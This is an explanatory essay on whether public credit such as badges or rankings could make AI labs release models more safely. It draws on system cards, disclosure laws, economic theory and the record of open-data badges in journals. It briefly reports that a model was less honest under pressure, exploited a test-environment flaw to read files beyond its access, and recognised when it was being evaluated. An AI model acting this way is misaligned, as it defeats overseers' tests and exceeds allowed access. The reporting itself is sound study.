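# Whether recognition and prestige can lead AI labs to release models more safely

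## What AI labs disclose at release, and what recognition could reward

A recognition mechanism is a reward of public credit or standing, such as a badge, award, ranking or citation, that has no legal force. Since the early 2010s, reformers in the open science movement have used such rewards to get researchers to share their data and report results that would otherwise go unpublished. These reformers want research that other people can check and reuse.

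Whenever AI companies release a model, they face a comparable choice about whether to publish what only they know about it. Publishing takes work, may embarrass the company or help a rival, and is still partly voluntary. Public credit might encourage companies to be more open and cautious, but it might also just lead them to produce better-looking documents while releasing models exactly as before.

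The companies that matter most here are the few that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. People in the field call them labs, though they also sell products.

### One model, from training to public use

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic, the American lab that makes the Claude models, released one frontier model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations have to apply for access.

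Testing starts before training is over. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous release, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes the company's procedure. Engineers save snapshots of the model during training. They also keep a "helpful-only" version so that testers can see what the model can do without any safeguards. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. The public hears nothing at this stage, and an outsider could not tell whether a lab skipped a test or ran it five times and kept the best result.

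A few outsiders then get access to the model. For the 5.2 model, one was METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR (2026) recorded its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before release, using remote access to the model and some information from Anthropic. It found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, and thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR was not paid. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the version Anthropic published. In October METR finished a broader assessment based on much more internal information, and it now refers readers to that assessment for a fuller account. Anthropic's release document contains the earlier, less informed summary.

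Labs largely decide which outsiders can test their models before release. Kelly (2026) wrote in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the UK government's AI Security Institute did not test Mythos 5.1, the September model, before release, the first time Anthropic had left it out. Two months later, the document for Mythos 5.2 again included the institute's tests, according to the section list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz's (2026) long commentary on that document.

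Next the lab compares the results with its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's main one is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which distinguishes two levels of ability for biological and chemical weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could stand in for the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

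Anthropic tells customers on its *Claude Fable 5.2* product page that when safeguards flag a question on biology or cybersecurity, an older and weaker model will often answer it. Security teams and life scientists can apply to verification programmes for fuller access. The company also keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default, for safety monitoring.

On release day the lab publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities, risks, tests and safeguards. The September card is more than 200 pages long. It covers, among other topics, dangerous abilities, cybersecurity, responses to harmful requests, the model's safety when it acts on a user's behalf, and its honesty. It describes the training data only vaguely, as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text from other models.

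Labs can continue to publish after a model's release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, opens with a dated list of corrections made two days after release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a redacted document from August, sets out the company's wider case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It also records updates to two thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy, on automated AI research and on novel weapons. A lab can therefore change the thresholds it set for itself, and a reader who sees only the system card may not notice.

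### Three practices worth rewarding

The first candidate for recognition is safety documentation, meaning the system card and the safety framework together. A good card is published with the model, identifies the version behind each result, and shows its corrections. Anthropic's September card states, section by section, whether testers used the safeguarded or the less restricted version. This matters because a reassuring result from the safeguarded version is weak evidence of what someone could do after getting round the safeguards. A good framework contains specific commitments. Poor documentation is published weeks late, offers only assurances that the company takes safety seriously, or changes without notice.

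Staged release means giving a model to a small or vetted group first and widening access as evidence comes in. If a company fixes the full launch date in advance, and nothing the early users find could change it, the early stage is a marketing preview. In a good staged release, the lab states its conditions for widening access and is willing to stop. It must also be able to withdraw access, which rules out open weights at the early stages, because a lab cannot recall a model's parameters once it has published them for anyone to download and run.

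By this standard, the November release is a mixed case. Fable and Mythos came out on the same day, so which model users could get depended more on trust than on timing. Releases were more staggered across the year. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on deeplearning.ai, notes that the predecessor, Mythos Preview, had strictly limited distribution from early April, before the public version arrived in June.

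Evaluation disclosure means publishing how a model was tested for danger and what the tests found, including unfavourable results. It overlaps with documentation, since the results usually appear in the system card, but it has a separate standard, which is whether an outsider could work out from the published tests if the lab drew the right conclusion. Anthropic's September card does well at disclosing unfavourable results. In it the company reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, that it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often, and that an outside tester had seen it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached.

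A lab can disclose a lot and still leave its conclusion hard to check. In one biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier Claude model. Of 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees with the conclusion but complains that nobody can tell what score would have changed it. This gap is serious because a lab that does not name the score beforehand can decide afterwards that any score is too low.

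Another gap concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic's tools linked such awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts from one automated audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Yet Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If the model behaves better when it senses a test, the audit makes it look better than it is, and the published percentage does not help readers correct for that.

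Recognition for staged release would reward a change in the release itself, one that loses the lab sales. A lab could earn recognition for documentation and disclosure just by improving its reports, without changing the model or the decision to release it. Better reports may still lead to safer releases, if staff run tests they would have skipped or hold back a model whose results would look bad in print, but that needs separate evidence.

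### The problem that recognition was meant to solve

Scientists faced a similar problem long before AI labs did. Sharing a dataset properly takes days or weeks, because someone has to clean the files, explain every variable, remove details that could identify participants, and answer questions from outside researchers. Those researchers get most of the benefit, since they may use the data to publish their own papers or find mistakes in the original. But committees that decide on jobs, promotions and grants look at publications, so even a young researcher who believes in open data can see that working on the next paper would help their career more.

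Striking results have also been easier to publish, which gives researchers a reason to leave failed studies unpublished, or to try several analyses and report only the one that worked.

Reformers could not easily rewrite the rules for hiring and promotion, so they tried to attach credit to the neglected work. They tried four main rewards:

- **Badges.** A journal prints a symbol on an article whose data are publicly available, so that readers can see at a glance who has shared.
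- **Guaranteed publication.** A journal reviews a study's question and methods before the results exist. If it approves them, it promises to publish whatever the study finds, a promise known as in-principle acceptance. The resulting article is a registered report. It builds on preregistration, the practice of recording hypotheses and an analysis plan before collecting data.
- **Awards and prizes.** Institutions and societies single out open or careful work for public praise, sometimes with money.
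- **Citation credit.** Other researchers cite a dataset as they would cite a paper, so that it counts towards its maker's record.

Guaranteed publication differs from the other rewards because researchers' careers already depend on publishing. The other rewards are extras that employers would have to come to value.

The labs' incentives similarly favor showing ability over safety. On its product page for Fable 5.2, Anthropic compares the model with others on 14 benchmarks, from coding to protein design. None of them measures safety, and the page refers readers to the system card for those results. Customers and journalists can rank labs on ability in seconds, but a lab gets credit for a candid system card only if readers are willing to work through 200 pages.

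### What the law already requires

Recognition deserves credit only for what it adds to legal duties, and those duties have grown quickly. The first came from California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). A California State Assembly committee analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency to make labs accountable.

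California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws. The strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as that report. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the originals for five years.

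SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company subject to it.

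Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main requirements are that large developers write, publish and follow a safety framework, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. They must also report an incident within 72 hours, which the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes as a stricter deadline than California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty for a first violation at $1 million. The legal minimum may rise further, because the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*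 (2026).

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits do not begin until 2028.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Makers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, though much of the paperwork goes to the European Commission rather than the public. The Next Web reported in August 2026, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, that the Commission had gained the power on 2 August to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine companies. A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic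 shows how it meets the Californian and European rules in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

Recognition could still reward much that the law doesn't require. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property, so much of what Anthropic publishes about honesty, bias, child safety or users' mental health goes beyond California's requirements. The statute requires summaries of test results, but not enough detail to check them. Large developers must disclose how far outsiders took part, but the wording seems to allow the answer "not at all". The statute also doesn't require a lab to start with a small group of users. Its drafters seem to have expected more from some companies than from others, since developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed the best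 practice in the industry.

California's law even gives large developers a small incentive to keep their frameworks vague. The state can fine them for breaking their own frameworks, so a developer that writes a strict rule for staged release takes on a legal risk it could mostly avoid by writing a vague one. Public credit for strict frameworks could help counter this incentive.

The new duties also make it harder to tell whether recognition works. Publishing a system card in California was voluntary before 2026, but it is now one way to comply with the law. Evidence that a ranking or an award improved system cards therefore has to come from the parts that no statute requires.

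## How recognition works as an incentive

Whether a badge or ranking changes anyone's behaviour depends on how much they value the recognition, how hard it is to earn honestly, and whether there is an easier way to get it. Economists developed much of the relevant theory between 1973 and 2006, in papers about job applicants, shopkeepers, schoolteachers and blood donors.

### Signals that cost the careful less

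An employer usually can't tell how productive an applicant will be. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) concluded that a credential can indicate productivity only if good workers need less time, effort or money to earn it than bad ones.

His example has two groups of workers, the first producing 1 unit of value each and the second producing 2. An amount of education y costs workers in the first group y but those in the second only y/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold y\*, and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who reaches the threshold ends up with 2 − y\*, which is less than 1 if y\* is above 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − y\*/2, which is more than 1 if y\* is below 2. So any threshold between 1 and 2 separates the two groups, and employers find that their hires are as productive as they expected.

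In this example, education reveals who was already productive but doesn't make anyone more productive. A safety badge could likewise show customers which labs were careful without making any lab more careful. Recognition can change conduct only if what a lab has to do to earn it is itself worth doing.

If a credential costs everyone the same, both groups make the same choice and employers learn nothing from it. Workers may still get it. With half the workers in each group, employers could pay 1.5 to people with the credential and 1 to people without it, and everyone would get it as long as y\* was below 0.5. Thresholds can also be wastefully high. Raising y\* from 1.1 to 1.9 costs each of the better workers another 0.4 without improving the sorting.

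By this test, the length of a system card is a poor signal, since a careless lab can fill 200 pages about as easily as a careful one. Giving an outside tester unrestricted access is a better signal because a lab that expects bad results has more to lose from it. Labs can also build a reputation for honesty, unlike Spence's job applicants, who he assumed enter the market too rarely to do so. Labs release several models a year, and readers can compare a lab's earlier claims with later evidence.

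### When silence counts as bad news

Sometimes a seller can prove how good a product is. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a box of 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet, but cannot lie. A buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and got a better price. Likewise, a buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six. The seller foresees this and announces the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result, which economists call unravelling, for a salesman who chooses which facts about a product to reveal.

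If unravelling worked for AI labs, customers and regulators would assume the worst about any test result a lab kept back. Labs would then publish nearly everything, and nobody would need to reward disclosure.

But the argument holds only if disclosure is free, as Grossman acknowledged. Suppose we change his example so that each apple is worth 1, every number of apples is equally likely, and proving the count costs the seller 10. A seller with q apples then gets q − 10 by proving the count. If all sellers below some cutoff stay silent, buyers will pay half the cutoff for an unlabelled box, which is its average value. A seller at the cutoff does equally well by proving the count or staying silent, so q − 10 = q/2, which makes the cutoff 20. Sellers with fewer than 20 apples stay silent, and buyers can't tell an empty box from one with 19.

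Buyers also have to know that the seller is holding something back. Milgrom's proof assumes that they can check the claim "I have reported everything I know", and outsiders can't check that about a lab's internal tests. Milgrom also found that when a buyer has time for only some of the facts, the seller will report the most favourable ones. The buyer isn't fooled, because he assumes that the missing facts are no better than the worst one he has seen, but he never learns what they are. Someone who reads only the summary of a 200-page system card is in a similar position.

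Competition between labs is another obstacle. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, modelled a lab that finds proof of a dangerous ability in its own model. A public warning lets defenders fix the weakness, but a rival may infer from it that the lab is ahead and speed up. The lab therefore warns only if the benefit exceeds the cost of preparing the report plus the expected loss from the rival's reaction. Labs with a valuable lead lose more when a rival chases them, so they withhold warnings more often. Outsiders can't tell from a lab's silence that it is withholding a warning, because labs that found nothing are silent too.

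In Ding's model, over a wide range of values, a bigger reward for warnings leads a lab to warn more often but also makes its rival more likely to speed up after each warning. If the lab's total benefit from warning doubles, it warns twice as often and the rival speeds up four times as often. Ding shows that voluntary warnings always reduce the expected risk when a lab's only motive is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, but this is not guaranteed when outsiders also reward warnings. Ding has no data on how rivals actually respond, and the result depends on the rival being close enough to catch up. The result also matters less for documents that reveal little about a lab's progress, such as a safety framework.

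### Effort follows the measure

Recognition can only reward what someone can observe, and most jobs include work that nobody observes well. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

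In the two-task case, the best reward for the measured task is proportional to m − d × u. Here m is the value of a little more measured work, u is the value of a little more unmeasured work, and d is the amount of unmeasured work a person drops for each extra unit of measured work. If an hour of drilling is worth 1, an hour spent on curiosity is worth 2, and each extra hour of drilling displaces half an hour spent on curiosity, the best reward is 1 − 0.5 × 2, or zero. If it displaces more than half an hour, rewarding drilling does harm.

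Holmstrom and Milgrom used similar reasoning to explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. The owner can easily measure lateness, but a builder who chases the bonus may skimp on care and attention to detail, which the owner values more but can't measure.

The warning does not always apply. When doing one task makes the other easier, d is negative and the employer should reward the measured task more. An employer can also give the two tasks to different people, so that rewarding one does not take time away from the other. Finally, the argument assumes that people do some of the unmeasured work without a reward, so it does not apply to a lab that was doing no unmeasured safety work.

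Recognition for system cards could either increase or reduce safety testing. A safety team with three weeks left before a launch may spend longer polishing the card and run fewer tests. But if the team can't write a section without running the test it describes, credit for the card will lead to more testing.

### Wanting to look good

*Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) distinguishes three reasons for doing a good deed: caring about the cause, wanting a material reward, and wanting to look good to others or oneself. A good reputation is pleasant to have and can also make someone a more attractive colleague or employee, but observers see only the deed and have to guess the motive.

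Paying people for good deeds makes it harder for observers to judge how generous they are. In a simple version of the model, observers give a good deed a weight of 1/(1 + r²y²) when judging generosity, where y is the rate of payment and r is how much people vary in their desire for money relative to how much they vary in generosity. If r is 1, the weight is 1 with no payment, one half when y is 1, and one fifth when y is 2. For people who care a lot about their image, this loss of credit can outweigh the payment, so they contribute less when paid.

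Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson in which 238 people could join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52% of women agreed to join. With a payment of about $7, 30% did, and when participants could give the money to a charity, 53% did. Men's rates under the same three conditions were 28%, 37% and 33%, and the rise with payment was not statistically significant. The model fits these figures if women care more than men about appearing caring, but Bénabou and Tirole assume this and do not test it.

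A badge comes with no money, so it avoids this problem, but publicity can also make people suspicious. If some people crave attention more than others, observers start to attribute good deeds to attention-seeking. Bénabou and Tirole calculate that once publicity is high, the motive it adds grows only with the cube root of publicity, so doubling the motive takes eight times as much publicity. AI companies already face this suspicion. After Anthropic warned in April 2026 that its unreleased Mythos Preview model had found serious flaws in widely used software, OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", as Ding recounts.

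The value of credit also depends on how many others have it. People gain honour for doing something good when few others do it, but once almost everyone does, the main effect is stigma for those who don't. If only a few people are badly motivated, stigma can grow faster than honour fades as more people join, so each new participant puts more pressure on the rest. The same badge might then end up being adopted by nearly everyone or nearly no one. Good excuses weaken the stigma because observers can't tell who was unwilling and who was unable. A lab that withholds test results on security grounds has such an excuse, which is sometimes valid.

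### When honest compliance pays

Suppose a badge for meeting a standard is worth B to a lab, and meeting the standard properly costs s. Box-ticking, or meeting the visible criterion without making the improvement it is meant to indicate, has a lower cost t. An outside check catches box-ticking with probability p, and the lab then loses the badge and suffers a further loss L.

Honest compliance earns the lab B − s. Box-ticking earns it (1 − p)B − pL − t on average. Honest compliance is therefore the better of the two when

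p(B + L) > s − t.

With the illustrative values B = 10, L = 5, s = 6 and t = 1, the condition becomes 15p > 5, so the check has to catch more than a third of the labs that only tick boxes. If it does, the lab complies and makes a net gain of 4.

If the cost of real compliance doubles to 12, the lab would lose 2 by complying, whatever the value of p, even though it would certainly get the badge. Box-ticking still earns 9 − 15p, which is positive when p is below 0.6. Above 0.6, the lab does best to go without the badge.

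| Chance that a check catches box-ticking | Average gain from box-ticking | Lab's best choice if s = 6 | Lab's best choice if s = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | Box-ticking | Box-ticking |
| 0.2 | 6 | Box-ticking | Box-ticking |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | Real compliance (gain of 4) | Box-ticking |
| 0.8 | −3 | Real compliance (gain of 4) | No badge |

If the reward is weak, stricter checking therefore leaves the scheme with no participants. That may still be better than a scheme full of unearned badges, which mislead people, but it doesn't make any lab safer. A harsher penalty doesn't help either. Raising L from 5 to 20 cuts the detection rate needed in the first case from one third to one sixth, but L doesn't appear in B − s, so raising it can't make honest participation worthwhile for a lab whose honest costs exceed the reward. Only a larger B or a smaller s can do that.

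Checks can also wrongly fail honest labs. If they fail one honest lab in ten, with the same consequences, the detection rate needed in the first case rises from 33% to 43%. With no check, p is zero and the badge costs careful and careless labs the same small amount, so under Spence's model nobody can use it to tell them apart. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) recommends that future commitments come with public verification.

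For a researcher, B includes pride, colleagues' respect, and, if committees notice the badge, a better chance of a job or grant. B is far larger for a registered report, where the reward is a publication.

Executives and staff may take pride in recognition. The rest of its benefit to a lab has to come through customers choosing a supplier, engineers choosing an employer, investors judging risk, or officials deciding whether the industry needs stricter rules. Some of this benefit goes to competitors. If one lab's good conduct persuades lawmakers to hold off on stricter rules, labs that did nothing to earn the reprieve also gain.

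B can also shrink over time, because readers give badges less credit once they learn that many were earned by box-ticking. If B falls from 10 to 5 in the first example, honest compliance at a cost of 6 is no longer worthwhile, but box-ticking still is as long as p is below 0.4. Weak checking can therefore drive out the honest labs first.

The cost s also differs between practices. Public credit that more than makes up for the cost of a fuller report may be far too little to make up for the sales a lab loses through a staged release.

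## Badges for open data: what they changed and what audits found

In January 2014 *Psychological Science*, a leading journal covering all areas of psychology, began printing open data badges at the top of articles. Once the journal had accepted a paper, its authors could apply for a badge by showing the editors that they had put all the data they could share digitally in an independent public repository. Each article with a badge also linked to the data. The journal offered similar badges for research materials, such as questionnaires, and for preregistration. It named the recipients on a public web page, *Authors Leading the Way in Open Science*.

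Authors received no money, and they applied for the badge after their papers were accepted, so it could not help them get published. A large effect from such a small reward would encourage anyone hoping to influence AI labs through public credit.

### Sharing before and after the badges

The main evidence for badges comes from *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* by Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues (2016). They examined all 2,478 empirical articles that five psychology journals published between January 2012 and May 2015. Psychological Science, the only one of the five to offer badges, published 838 of them. Before starting, each coder had to match a reference set of answers at least 95% of the time.

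In the two years before the badges, an average of 2.5% of Psychological Science articles reported open data. Afterwards the average was 22.8%, and the rate rose every half-year, from 12.8% in early 2014 to 39.4% in early 2015. In the other four journals, the average fell from 3.3% to 2.1%. Reports of open materials rose less at Psychological Science, from 12.7% to 30.3%, and barely changed in the other journals.

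Authors can write that their data are open without making them available, so the coders followed the links to websites and repositories. They recorded whether the data were there, matched the article's description, looked usable, and covered every study in the article.

| Articles reporting data at a website or repository | Number | Available | Correct | Usable | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
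| Four comparison journals | 37 | 15 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Psychological Science before badges | 10 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Psychological Science after, with a badge | 46 | 46 | 42 | 35 | 38 |
| Psychological Science after, without a badge | 18 | 14 | 13 | 10 | 7 |

All 46 articles with a badge had available data, and 38 (83%) had complete data. Of the 18 articles that reported open data but had no badge, 14 had available data and 7 (39%) had complete data. Readers in 2015 could therefore trust a badge much more than an author's statement alone.

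That gap does not measure the badge's effect on authors, though, because researchers with tidy files could qualify with less work and so may have been more likely to apply, and the editors made a simple check before awarding a badge. A better test is to count complete datasets among all the journal's articles. The percentages imply about 518 empirical articles before the badges and about 320 afterwards. Two of the earlier articles (0.4%) linked to complete data, compared with 45 of the later ones (14%). Both figures are slightly low, because the coders did not check data inside an article or its supplement, but actual sharing clearly rose along with reported sharing.

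Authors also began storing their data in safer places. Before the badges, one of the 13 Psychological Science articles with open data used an independent repository. Afterwards, 52 of 73 did, probably because the badge's rules required it.

Nobody assigned the badges at random, so something else may have caused the rise. Researchers who already shared their data may have started sending more papers to Psychological Science. Kidwell and colleagues find this implausible. Without badges, fewer than 3% of articles in these journals reported open data, Psychological Science rejected about 93% of submissions, and many of the 2014 articles were submitted before the journal announced the policy. The timing is good evidence against this explanation for the 2014 figures, but weaker evidence for the 39.4% in early 2015, because sympathetic researchers had by then had a year to notice the badges.

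The journal's other reforms are harder to rule out as a cause. Hardwicke, Bohn and colleagues point out in *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges* (2021) that around the same time, the journal removed word limits on methods and results sections and began asking authors to disclose details such as excluded data. Rowhani-Farid and Barnett report in *Badges for sharing data and code at Biostatistics* (2018) that the critic Hilda Bastian counted four other changes in 2014. The comparison journals cannot isolate the effect of badges, since any of these changes could have caused a difference between them and Psychological Science. A longer methods section does not put a dataset online, so the other changes seem unlikely to have produced most of a ninefold rise. But together they showed authors what the editors cared about, and some authors may have responded to that more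 than to the badge.

Accounts differ on whether the early growth continued. Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett's *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?* (2020) cites a 2017 study that found the rise stopped in 2016. The Association for Psychological Science (APS), which publishes the journal, describes a steady increase over the eight years after the badges were introduced. If there was a pause, it did not last, because by April 2019 the journal had published an issue in which every research article had an open data badge.

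### Smaller changes at other journals

Biostatistics used badges before Psychological Science did. Starting in July 2009, it printed letters on the first page of its articles: D if the data were available, C if the code was available, and R if an editor had also tested whether the results could be reproduced. For each year from 2006 to 2013, Rowhani-Farid and Barnett sampled 30 articles from Biostatistics and 30 from Statistics in Medicine, a similar journal without badges.

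Data sharing at Biostatistics rose by an estimated 7.6 percentage points after the journal introduced badges, with a plausible range of 2 to 15 points. That was almost four times the earlier rate, which was very low. Sharing had already begun to rise before the badges, perhaps because the journal encouraged authors to post supplementary files or had appointed an editor for reproducibility in 2006. The badges had no detectable effect on code sharing.

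Rowhani-Farid and Barnett tested the links in the 76 Biostatistics articles that linked to data or code, and found at least one broken link in 49 of them. The publisher had lost some of the files when it changed platforms in 2017. The badge is a letter printed on an article's first page, and it stays there after the data are gone, so if a scheme checks only once, more of its badges will become false over time.

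In a badge pilot at BMC Microbiology, staff checked each paper's data statement themselves. *Do Open Data Badges Influence Author Behaviour?* (Pearce and Grant, 2020) reports that 65 of 210 papers (31%) earned a badge, compared with 20% that would have qualified in the three months before the pilot. Pearce and Grant, who both worked for the journal's publisher, Springer Nature, acknowledge that this proves little. The journal received more genetics papers during the pilot, and geneticists usually have to deposit their data anyway. Only two badges went to papers whose authors didn't have to.

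Of the 18 authors who answered a survey, eight also said they were unaware of the scheme, so the badge could not have motivated them to share data. Eight of the 18 respondents had received a badge, but only one of those eight knew it, because the journal did not notify winners. Together with the extra genetics papers, this suggests that the badge explains little of the rise at BMC Microbiology.

The pilot also shows how standards slip once staff have to apply them every week. Springer Nature had dropped the requirement that outsiders be able to reproduce the results, because its team could not assess this rigorously at scale. It had planned to require authors to share all their data, but began accepting partial datasets during the pilot because the stricter rule would have led to far fewer badges.

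### A randomised trial at BMJ Open

Rowhani-Farid and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the badge with a randomised trial at BMJ Open, a medical journal. Authors could opt in when they submitted a paper. The team randomly divided 160 papers into two groups of 80 and emailed the authors about data sharing at the journal. Only one group's email offered an open data badge to those who put their data in a public repository.

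After journal rejections and a few other exclusions, 57 papers remained in the badge group and 54 in the control group. Two papers in each group, about 4%, shared their data.

The odds of sharing were therefore 2 to 55 with the offer and 2 to 52 without it. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.9, where 1 would mean no difference. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.1 to 9.0, so the trial can't rule out a large increase or a large decrease in sharing. If about 4% of authors share without a badge, an odds ratio of 9 means that about 26% share with one, and an odds ratio of 0.1 means that fewer than one in 200 do.

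Only four authors across both groups shared their data. If two more in the badge group had done so, the odds ratio would have been about 2. The team had wanted 171 papers per group but recruited too slowly. They calculated that 80 per group would give a 60% chance of detecting a rise in sharing from 8% to 20%, but they analysed fewer papers than that, and the sharing rate was lower than they had assumed.

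The trial does provide evidence against an effect as large as the one at Psychological Science. A rise from 2.5% to 39.4% gives an odds ratio of about 25, and a rise from 2.5% to 22.8% gives about 11.5. Both are outside the trial's interval. The volunteers were also probably keener on data sharing than most authors, which makes the low rate more discouraging.

But this is hard to test in medicine. Patients' records are confidential, and 56% of the papers in each group offered data only on request. The treatment was also weak. Brian Nosek co-wrote the Psychological Science study and co-founded the Center for Open Science, which maintains the badge criteria. He told the team that badges probably need a stronger signal from the journal. Psychological Science had displayed them on articles, on its website and in weekly emails, whereas the BMJ Open authors got one private message.

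His suggestion came after the result, but it fits Bénabou and Tirole's point about wanting to look good. A badge is worth more to an author whose colleagues know what it means and have started to collect badges themselves. To test this, researchers would have to randomise whole journals, which would cost much more. Public ratings of AI labs would resemble the Psychological Science scheme more than the email, since a handful of companies would see one another's results. The trial is therefore weak evidence that such ratings would fail.

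### Rerunning the analyses

A dataset can be available and complete but still not very useful. Under the journal's submission guidelines, authors could earn the badge by publishing the data "necessary to reproduce the reported result". An outsider who repeats the original analysis on that data should therefore get the same numbers. This standard is less demanding than replication, in which someone runs the study again with new participants.

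Hardwicke and colleagues tested whether the shared data reproduced the published numbers in 25 articles with badges from 2014 and 2015. They made the test easy to pass by drawing all 25 from a group whose data the earlier coders had already judged accessible, correct, complete and understandable, and by choosing fairly simple analyses. From each article they took a set of numbers behind one important finding, 789 in all, and counted a discrepancy of 10% or more as major.

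The team reproduced every number in nine articles (36%) without help, and in six more after writing to the authors. The other ten (40%) still had major discrepancies or lacked information the team needed. Most of the problems came from unclear or incomplete descriptions of the analyses, and sometimes the authors could not reproduce their own numbers either.

These failures were less serious than the number of affected articles suggests. Only 37 of the 789 numbers (5%) still had a major discrepancy at the end, and none of the discrepancies seemed to undermine an article's conclusion, although in three cases the team could not finish the check. Outsiders often could not redo work that the badge had certified as reproducible, but the badge had not attracted bad science.

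An earlier audit by Hardwicke's group covered 35 articles in the journal Cognition, which required authors to share their data. With authors' help, the auditors could reproduce 22 of them (63%), about the same as the 60% at Psychological Science. In these small samples, authors who had volunteered for a badge documented their work no better than authors who were required to share their data.

In *What's in a badge?* (2023), Crüwell, Apthorp, Baker and nine other researchers applied a stricter test to all 14 research articles from the April 2019 issue, the first in which every research article had an open data badge. At least three researchers worked on each article, first separately and then together, without asking the original authors for help.

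Of the 14 articles, one was rated exactly reproducible and three essentially reproducible, with small differences in the decimals or obvious typing errors. Six were rated partly reproducible, one mostly not, and three not at all. Some data was available for all 14, but eight lacked the code or other information needed to repeat the analysis exactly.

Some of these failures may have occurred because old code often stops working when software changes. Crüwell and colleagues accept that the five articles that shared both data and code but failed the exact test might have passed it when they were submitted. The sample was also small, covering one issue of one journal. The results don't show a decline since 2015, because Crüwell and colleagues tried to reproduce whole articles, while Hardwicke's team checked a few paragraphs of each.

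The authors had not necessarily broken the rules. The journal's guidelines required them to share annotated code, but the form they filled in had them confirm that they had given "sufficient information" and did not mention code. In a note published with the audit, the journal's editor, Patricia Bauer, apologised for the discrepancy and said the form had since been reworded. She also suspected that many authors had shared data for other reasons, such as helping colleagues to try new analyses. Several authors added the missing files once they heard about the audit.

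This is box-ticking, though it could have happened without anyone being cynical. Authors certified their own compliance, and the journal checked at most that the files existed. An author who spent another week on documentation got the same badge as one who uploaded a spreadsheet with unexplained column names.

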